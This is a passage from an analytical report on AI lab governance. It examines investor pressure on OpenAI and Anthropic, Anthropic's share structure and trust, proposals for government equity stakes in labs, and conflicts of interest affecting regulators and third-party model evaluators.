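OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its promised investment, and that much of it was in cloud credits. According to Forbes, some venture investors hoped to force the board to give in through a staff revolt, a lawsuit and a decision by Microsoft to withhold those credits. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to withhold them. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Microsoft had the rights and the people to carry on if OpenAI disappeared, and that it was "below them, above them, around them".

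In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said the board had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The proposal went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever also recalled Toner saying that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. Pressure from investors and staff has much less effect on a board that would rather see the company close than run it badly.

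This was less clearly a dispute about safety. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), and Microsoft did not ask OpenAI to drop any particular safeguard. But some of the distrust came from what Altman had told directors about safety approvals, and most of the people who had questioned him lost their board seats. Investors can therefore weaken a lab's safety oversight by helping to remove the people responsible for it, even without opposing any safety measure.

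OpenAI has since strengthened the legal basis for some of that oversight. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee within its nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but many of the other directors also sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit itself owns a large stake in the company. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker.

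None of this would stop an investor from offering jobs to the lab's staff.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its models.

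Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed it with Andy Jassy of Amazon, who warned the government about a Claude model three months later. The investors may have wanted Anthropic to soften its tone or find wording that both sides would accept, without abandoning its limits. The reporting does not show that any investor asked Anthropic to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

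Investors had a strong reason to want a settlement. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but the designation could also drive away companies that worked for the military. Anthropic told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A February funding round had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost its owners $3.8 billion, 19 times the contract's maximum value. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would mostly have harmed people outside the company, so investors would have borne little of that harm.

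Microsoft, which had promised to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, filed a brief asking the court to block the designation temporarily. This is the best example of a large investor backing a lab that had accepted a commercial loss to keep a safety limit. But Microsoft also sold products that used Claude, and it was a major defence contractor that would have had to remove Claude from its military work. The brief would have made business sense even if Microsoft had owned no shares in Anthropic and had no opinion about autonomous weapons.

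Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government. Courts have since disagreed about the designations, and the dispute has continued. Despite the investors' fears, the company's value rose, at least in the short run. Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and by June investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Most of that increase probably reflected business demand rather than admiration for Anthropic's stand, but the refusal evidently did not deter new investors.

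### The New York City comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 city workers and retirees. On 14 October 2026 he wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its public offering until it had fully answered the safety, governance and development concerns it had raised itself. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow its development of advanced models. Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the offering.

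Levine also argued that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could lower Anthropic's share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). But *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (方, 2026) reports that the funds held only about $7 million of Anthropic shares, out of $330 billion in total assets.

An investor with a small stake has little influence over a lab but is freer to demand caution. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the New York funds would lose about $350,000, while Amazon would lose about $8.1 billion. If an AI accident lowered the value of the funds' other investments by just 0.1%, they would lose $330 million. Even a 1% chance of such an accident would mean an expected loss of $3.3 million, more than nine times what the funds would lose from the delay.

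This reasoning applies to any investor that owns a small stake in almost every company. Such an investor bears part of the harm that a lab does to other companies, which an investor that owned only the lab would ignore. But a large pension fund usually owns shares in chip makers and cloud companies too, so it could lose much more from a long pause in AI development than from a delay to one company's listing.

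Anthropic contacted Levine after receiving the letter, but no public agreement followed. On 15 October, the day after the letter was dated, Anthropic announced that it would give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access its employees have. Levine probably did not prompt this decision, because Amodei had proposed putting outside auditors in the leading labs in September, and Altman and Musk had supported the idea.

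البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports that Levine repeated the warning at the start of November. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution over the offering. Anthropic's shares still began trading on 19 November.

A delay probably would not have made Anthropic's models safer. A company can keep training models while it is private, and the offering forced Anthropic to publish its ownership, contracts and governance rules. The best argument for Levine's request is that a company is most willing to make promises to investors just before it asks them for money. Once it has sold the shares, investors have less to bargain with. That argument depends on enough investors being willing to refuse the shares, and Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers.

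### Shareholder proposals at the cloud companies

Shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon can also put proposals about AI to a vote at annual meetings. At Microsoft, about 21% of the votes in December 2023 supported a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and about 36% a year later supported a request for a report on how the company obtains its training data. A misinformation proposal at Alphabet received just under a fifth of the votes in 2024, and a proposal at Amazon for a board committee on AI received about a tenth.

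The low figure at Alphabet understates the support among outside investors. Its founders control about half of the votes, so if they opposed the proposal, more than a third of the remaining votes favoured it. Even a majority would not have forced any of the companies to act, because such proposals are only requests.

These votes show that a sizeable minority of shareholders want more information about AI, but not that they want slower releases. The proposals concerned misinformation, data and board oversight, not whether a dangerous model should go on sale, and they were addressed to companies that invest in the labs, not to the labs. Amazon's shareholders could still use the same procedure to ask Amazon how it handles dangers it finds in Claude. They cannot use it at Anthropic, because Amazon's shares there carry no votes.

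### How Anthropic limits shareholders' power

Anthropic designed its shares so that outside investors could not take over the company. It is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

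The company has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, who share a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
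| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a single share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders can keep their voting majority even if they give away 98% of their shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so other shareholders could decide the matter. Otherwise, according to the prospectus, Class A holders' votes will generally make no difference.

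Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the Trust less independent of company management.

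Outside shareholders would also struggle to make the Trust do its job. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that only investors with at least 10% of a defined pool of voting power can sue to enforce the trust agreement. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it throughout the case. At the offer price, it would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's non-voting shares would presumably not count toward the 10%.

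Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public interest. But it protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved their decision. A shareholder could therefore sue fairly easily but would have little chance of overturning a decision to release a model.

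Founder control prevents Anthropic's investors from voting out the directors, whether for refusing a military contract or, in the case of an investor like Levine, for recklessness. The value of this protection depends on the judgement of the founders and trustees.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer, not the Trust, normally decide whether a new model's risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The board and the Trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little risk beyond what other AI systems already pose. Sharma regards these as real safeguards, but asks what would happen if the managers, board and Trust disagreed while a delay was costing the company money.

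### Influence without votes

Anthropic's biggest investors can still put pressure on it as suppliers, customers and lenders, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so postponing an important model could reduce both sales and investment. Employees also own shares and may object to a delay that lowers their value. Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares. Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

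In one view, investors mainly put commercial pressure on safety, because they need the lab to grow and bear little of the harm it does to outsiders. Founder control and the Trust would then be useful because they keep investors away from decisions about model releases. The events of November 2023 are the strongest evidence for this view, although OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back as much as the investors did.

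The opposite view is that investors restrain founders who might otherwise take reckless risks. Investors could lose their whole stake in a serious accident, and they are often less attached to a project than the people who built it. Levine's letter and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 both fit this view. If this view is right, giving founders a permanent majority removes a useful check, and a structure that Anthropic adopted to protect its mission could make a bad decision harder to reverse.

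Both views describe some investors well. A diversified pension fund has good financial reasons to want caution, but it has no inside knowledge of the models and little power over the lab. Amazon and Google have that knowledge and power, but they also have much more to lose from a delay. Microsoft supported Anthropic's limits in court, but no large investor in these cases withheld money or computing power until a lab made a model safer.

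Sharma suggests testing a lab's safety promises by asking its finance chief to plan for a 90-day launch delay. If Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon for computing power were spread evenly over the length of their contracts, it would owe the two companies roughly $7 billion during the delay. Sales of older models would cover some of that. Without using any voting rights, Google and Amazon could make the delay easier by postponing their bills or harder by insisting on payment.

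## Can a government own part of a lab and still regulate it?

A government can restrict an AI model by law without owning any of the lab that made it. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Officials were also discussing that month whether the government should own shares in the labs. If it did, it would lose money whenever its own orders lowered a lab's value.

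### The 2026 proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading US lab to do the same. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*), or about $125 for each American.

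The shares might go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* also mentions "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Nobody has said publicly who would vote the shares. No other lab had agreed to take part by July, and a source told NOTUS in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

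Trump welcomed the idea of the government taking stakes in AI labs, telling reporters on 5 June that stakes would give Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). But the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). There is no public sign that any lab has handed over shares since then, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

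Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a much larger, compulsory stake in AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each company would pay in new shares, enough to give the government half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would fall from 14.6% to 7.3%, and Amazon would lose about $80 billion if Anthropic's total value stayed the same.

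A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to the same party.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. As of August, it had one sponsor and had made no further progress, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Unless it passes, it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it passed, companies or their shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional.

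### Shareholder and regulator

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". Purser fears the government would become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the labs grow.

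If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion, a public fund with 5% of OpenAI would lose $4.3 billion, and one with half would lose $42.6 billion. In principle, neither loss should change the government's decision. A government that serves the whole public should already count American shareholders' losses as a cost of the delay, and moving some of the shares into a public fund does not increase that cost.

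A government's stake in a lab distorts its regulatory decisions if officials care more about the public fund than about other people's money. They might, because voters are more likely to notice a $4 billion loss to the fund than an accident that regulators prevented.

That danger is greatest when the department that restricts models is also responsible for the shares. The Commerce Department holds the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. It also administers export controls and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Sanders's commission would sit in the Treasury, whose secretary led the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain has a similar overlap. The department that houses the UK AI Security Institute is also responsible for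 the country's efforts to invest in domestic AI companies, for which the government launched a £500 million fund in 2026.

A government with shares only in OpenAI could profit by restricting Anthropic. Altman's suggestion that every lab contribute shares would remove that incentive if the stakes were equal. But it would also give the government more reason to avoid rules that slow the whole industry, since, as with Nvidia's holdings, those rules would cost it money.

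A lab might also offer shares in the hope of gentler treatment. News of the 5% proposal came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, worries that labs could use government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. Small companies could then face stricter rules than the labs that the government partly owns.

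The US government has already taken a share of sales that its own security rules restrict. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The government could earn this money only by allowing the sales, but the money may not have been the deciding factor, since officials also argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

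### Control, taxes and separation

Sanders answers the objection in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* by arguing that votes and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but could not pass one alone. It would receive shares of every class in proportion, so at Anthropic it would presumably also get half the votes that now belong to the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The fund's directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

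A 5% stake would give the government much less power. The government owns 9.9% of Intel, but it has no board seat or special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its board, so a 5% shareholder would probably have very little influence there.

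A government can also get information about a lab without owning part of it. Bank examiners inspect the records of banks in which the state has no shares. In a June 2026 executive order, the president asked labs to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release, and Congress could make such a review compulsory.

Board seats might even make regulation harder. If government directors had voted to release a model, a regulator who restricted it would be telling the public that another part of the government had made a mistake. For much the same reason, audit law bars accountants from auditing their own work.

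A second reply is that the government already has a financial interest in the labs through taxes. The federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5% owner has a claim on 5% of the remaining 79 cents, or about 4 cents. A 5% stake would therefore raise the government's interest in a lab's profits only from 21% to about 25%, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%.

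This is a good argument against treating a 5% stake as entirely new, but taxes and shares differ in ways that matter to a regulator. If customers leave OpenAI for Google, the Treasury can tax Google's profits instead, but a fund that holds shares only in OpenAI loses money. Labs also pay little tax while they make losses, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. OpenAI's shares, however, could lose value as soon as investors heard about a delay.

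The most promising reply is that the fund could be independent of the regulators. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but one ministry manages the shares and a separate authority regulates offshore safety. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, studied ten oil-producing countries and found that this kind of separation had worked where institutions were capable and political parties competed for power. However, they judged success by how well each country had developed its oil industry rather than by safety.

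Sanders's bill would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependants from owning shares in the AI companies it covers. Nobody who had worked for such a company in the previous two years could join the commission, and members could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The commission would also have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

These rules cover the commissioners' private interests but not the fund's own interest. The commission would have to promote "financial solvency" as well as public safety. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, but the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies make no profit. If households expected the commission to send them $1,000 a year, it would have good reason to want the labs to become profitable quickly.

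The bill would remove some other conflicts of interest. It would bar companies with other lines of business from owning an AI company, so Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, would have to give up its Anthropic shares or break itself up. The government would then be both an owner of Anthropic and its regulator.

A single owner with half of every lab might also be able to slow them all at once, so no lab would have to fear losing customers by being careful. But the bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, which might rule out a joint delay. American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce this ban, since the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals.

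The government could avoid much of the conflict by selling the labs' shares and buying a wide range of other investments. Alaska's fund similarly receives part of the state's oil revenue and invests it around the world, so its value does not depend on a few oil companies. OpenAI's April plan also proposed diversified investments. Taxing the labs in cash would be simpler still. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston called for a tax in response to the 5% plan.

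### Publicly owned polluters

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership of the labs if they fail as businesses. The labs would become public agencies under democratic oversight. This would remove the pressure from private shareholders, but public bodies also break safety rules.

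*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often publicly and privately owned facilities broke two US environmental laws, and how often regulators penalised them. It covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, mostly with data from the 2000s and early 2010s. The table gives the average differences after adjusting for other facility characteristics.

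| Law and facilities | Violations at public facilities, compared with private ones | Penalties for public violators, compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely to be out of compliance; 20% more likely to have a high-priority violation | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction; 20% less likely to receive a fine |
| Safe Drinking Water Act: water utilities | 14% more health violations; 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

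Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers often find it harder than private companies do to pay for compliance, because they need political approval to raise taxes or prices. They also argue that public managers can ask politicians for help, and that they fear fines less than companies that have to satisfy investors.

The results suggest that regulators go easier on other public bodies, and that public ownership does not by itself make managers more careful. They are not direct evidence that regulators protect their own investments, because the regulator often did not own the facility. Local governments owned many of the public facilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the laws. Public and private facilities may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

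A small stake would weaken penalties much less than full ownership would. If the government fined OpenAI $1 billion, a public fund that owned 5% of the company would bear $50 million of the fine, leaving the public with a net gain of $950 million. With a 50% stake, the net gain would fall to $500 million, and with full ownership it would be zero, because the government would be paying the fine to itself.

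### Intel and General Motors

The government's stake in Intel cost $8.9 billion in August 2025 and was worth $42 billion by July 2026. No published study appears to test whether regulators have treated Intel more gently since the government bought its stake. The Federal Trade Commission cleared Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of Intel shares in December 2025, but a purchase that small might well have passed even if the government had owned no shares. Intel also does not need a safety regulator's permission to release each new chip, so its case may reveal little about the regulation of AI models.

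The deal did reduce the government's existing influence. Roytburg reports that it cancelled conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had allowed the government to reclaim money or share in profits. Outsiders would also struggle to check the government's other investments for favouritism. By July 2026, the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals through at least four agencies, and there was no single public list of them.

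General Motors is a closer parallel, because its regulator had to decide whether a product was dangerous. The US government took about 61% of the car maker in July 2009 as part of a rescue. Some GM cars had a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, considered the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010, but the agency did not open a formal investigation. The government sold its last shares in December 2013, and GM began recalling the cars two months later. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

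The government's stake may have made no difference, although the timing looks suspicious. The regulator first passed up an investigation two years before the government owned any shares. GM had also failed to report what it knew, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed the regulator's weak data analysis and poorly trained staff. The case shows how hard it would be to prove bias at an agency that also makes ordinary mistakes.

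### Officials' own shares

An official can have a conflict of interest even if the government owns nothing. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or a prospective employer. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. The statute concerns private interests, so a public stake in OpenAI would not stop a Treasury official from making decisions about OpenAI's models.

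The statute does not apply to the president. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government took its stake, according to ethics filings that Roytburg cites. The White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

The official who appoints an employee can waive the ban if the employee's interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, the technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, received a waiver for each field in 2025. The White House reasoned that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings, and that the rest were too small to influence him. The New York Times later counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself. He is no longer a special government employee, but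 he still advises the White House.

Judging a holding by its share of the official's wealth is reasonable, but a waiver leaves that judgement to the official's employer, which may badly want to keep the official. Investments also don't reliably predict an official's views. Sacks, for example, opposed government stakes in the labs, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

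The criminal statute also covers CAISI's employees, but federal ethics rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies when a matter involves particular companies. Unless CAISI has a stricter rule, an employee could own about 130 Anthropic shares at the 2 December price and legally help to test Claude, whereas a single share would disqualify an auditor. The exemption does not cover OpenAI because its shares are not listed.

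Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code allows them to own shares, but they must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their work. They must also stay out of decisions that could affect their investments. The code has no exemption for small holdings, so as written it is stricter than the American rule. But employers, not the criminal courts, normally deal with breaches.

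### Would a dividend weaken support for safety rules?

A public fund could give voters their own financial reason to oppose safety rules. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a safety rule cut the value of the labs by 5%, each person would lose about $50 a year. If the fund held only a 5% stake in OpenAI, the same payout rate would give each person about $6 a year, and the rule would reduce that by about 30 cents.

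Neither loss seems large enough to turn a worried public against regulation, but either would be easy to advertise. Under Sanders's plan, a lab could tell a family of four that a new rule would cost them $200 a year, while the family could not easily work out how much safer the rule would make them.

Alaska has the longest experience with such payments. Its fund, now worth $91 billion, has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The amount peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Alaskans defend the dividend fiercely. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend part of the fund's earnings on the state budget.

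The dividend did not stop Alaska from tightening its safety rules after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off its coast in 1989. The next year, the state passed a law that required tanker operators to be able to contain and clean up a 300,000-barrel spill within 72 hours.

But Alaska is an easy test, because its fund is so diversified that a rule that raised oil companies' costs would hardly change the next dividend. A fund that held only AI shares would give voters a more direct reason to oppose rules that raised AI companies' costs. No study seems to have measured whether the dividend affects Alaskans' support for regulating the oil industry.

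American opinion does not yet suggest a conflict between wanting a share of the labs and wanting to restrain them. In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of the labs' stock to a public fund. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by NOTUS, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. But respondents in both polls were not yet receiving money from the labs.

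An experiment in England suggests that owning shares can change people's politics. *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) describes how participants were given money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on economic policy and on questions such as whether people deserve their success. The researchers attribute this mainly to greater familiarity with markets and less distrust of them, so even small dividends might make people friendlier to AI companies. But the participants chose and managed their own investments, and people who only receive a yearly payment might change their views less.

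## How independent are the organisations that test AI models for safety?

Government institutes, nonprofits and private companies all test AI models for dangers. None of the best-known testers is publicly known to own shares in a lab. But labs own parts of some testing companies, and charities that fund AI safety work may own parts of a lab. Nearly every tester also needs a lab's permission to examine a model before its release.

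### Who pays the testers

Taxpayers fund CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute, so neither has to please a lab to pay its staff, but both depend on politicians. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. After the Trump administration renamed it, it looked likely to switch from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it has continued to test models. Chris Fall became its director in 2026 after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job under pressure after four days.

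METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". However, it uses "significant free tokens" from the labs. Tokens are the units of text by which labs charge for their models, so METR would otherwise have to buy them.

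METR turns down fees from the labs, which is expensive because it has to compete with them for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that the labs' arguments for the safety of their models are increasingly complex, and that judging them takes people who could otherwise work at a lab.

Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their users, charges labs for its work. Under its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any work where pay is "contingent upon the outcome". It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also says it recuses "any individual who is considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation.

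Apollo's rule on shares is weaker than the one for financial auditors, because one tester's shareholding would not disqualify the whole organisation. Apollo would only remove that person from the evaluation. This is a reasonable compromise for a small organisation, but someone at Apollo has to decide what counts as a financial interest.

The table compares the published rules of several organisations that evaluate AI models or study their risks.

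| Organisation | Payment from labs | Rules on gifts, grants and financial interests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but accepts free tokens | No donations from lab employees; discloses conflicts it cannot remove | METR |
| Apollo Research | Market price, whatever the result | No grants or investments outside its contracts; staff with a financial interest step aside | Apollo Research |
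| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large labs | Not reported | Transformer |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Not reported | No published policy on donations from lab employees as of March 2026 | Transformer |

The last two rows come from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a news site about AI.

Apollo's policy removes the incentive to give a favourable verdict in return for a bonus, but a lab that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire another evaluator next time. Auditors face the same problem, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters. Tech Policy Press warns that small evaluators are especially vulnerable because one AI company may supply much of their income.

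Suppose a lab pays $2 million of an evaluator's $5 million budget, and a harsh report would raise the risk of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $400,000, or 8% of its budget. By comparison, Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, got about 0.6% of its revenue from Enron.

### When a lab owns part of a tester

A lab can also buy shares in the company that tests its models. Scale AI sold labs labelled data for training models and had a research group that tested models. In February 2025 it agreed to develop new tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025). Scale presented itself as the institute's first independent evaluator. A lab could ask Scale to test a model and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. The government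 would not have to build a costly testing operation of its own.

Four months later, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale. Meta also builds AI models, so Scale would have been testing the models of its largest investor and of that investor's rivals. Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* that Meta's 49% stake carried no voting rights. But Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit and kept a seat on Scale's board.

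Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief initially said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI was phasing out the work. In July, after losing Google and OpenAI, Scale laid off 200 people from its data-labelling business, according to TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*.

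It is unclear what became of Scale's agreement with the institute. Auditors may not take a direct investment from a client, and under that rule Scale could not have tested Meta's models as an independent evaluator. Testing Google's or OpenAI's models would also have been awkward, since a poor result could have helped Meta.

The reaction of Scale's customers shows that making a stake non-voting does not always reassure people. But they seem to have worried mainly about secrecy. Fortune (2025) reported concerns that the deal might let Meta learn about its rivals' AI development. A lab suffers directly if a competitor sees its plans, so it has much more reason to leave a company that might reveal them than a tester that judges its models too kindly. Scale's loss of customers is therefore weak evidence that the market would punish a biased evaluator.

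Other labs have invested in companies that could help check AI models. Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round in 2025 for Goodfire, which develops ways to examine what happens inside a model. If Goodfire certified that Claude was safe, its tie to Anthropic would make the certificate less convincing. The investment could still make models safer by paying for better tools, which other researchers could use to reach their own conclusions.

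OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws and can compare models from different labs. OpenAI now controls a tool that people can use to look for weaknesses in its competitors' models as well as its own. However, the software's results are easier to check than an evaluator's judgement, because a customer who distrusts a result can run the same test with another tool.

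Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for labs, has a less direct tie to OpenAI through a shared investor. Sequoia Capital, which owns shares in OpenAI, helped lead Irregular's $80 million fundraising in 2025. The credit rating agency Moody's had the same kind of tie to the companies it favoured, but there is no public evidence of a similar bias at Irregular.

### Donors who own shares in a lab

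A nonprofit evaluator that refuses all investment may still depend on a lab's share price if its donors' wealth is in the lab's shares. Anthropic's owners have promised enormous sums to charity, mostly in shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the main commitments.

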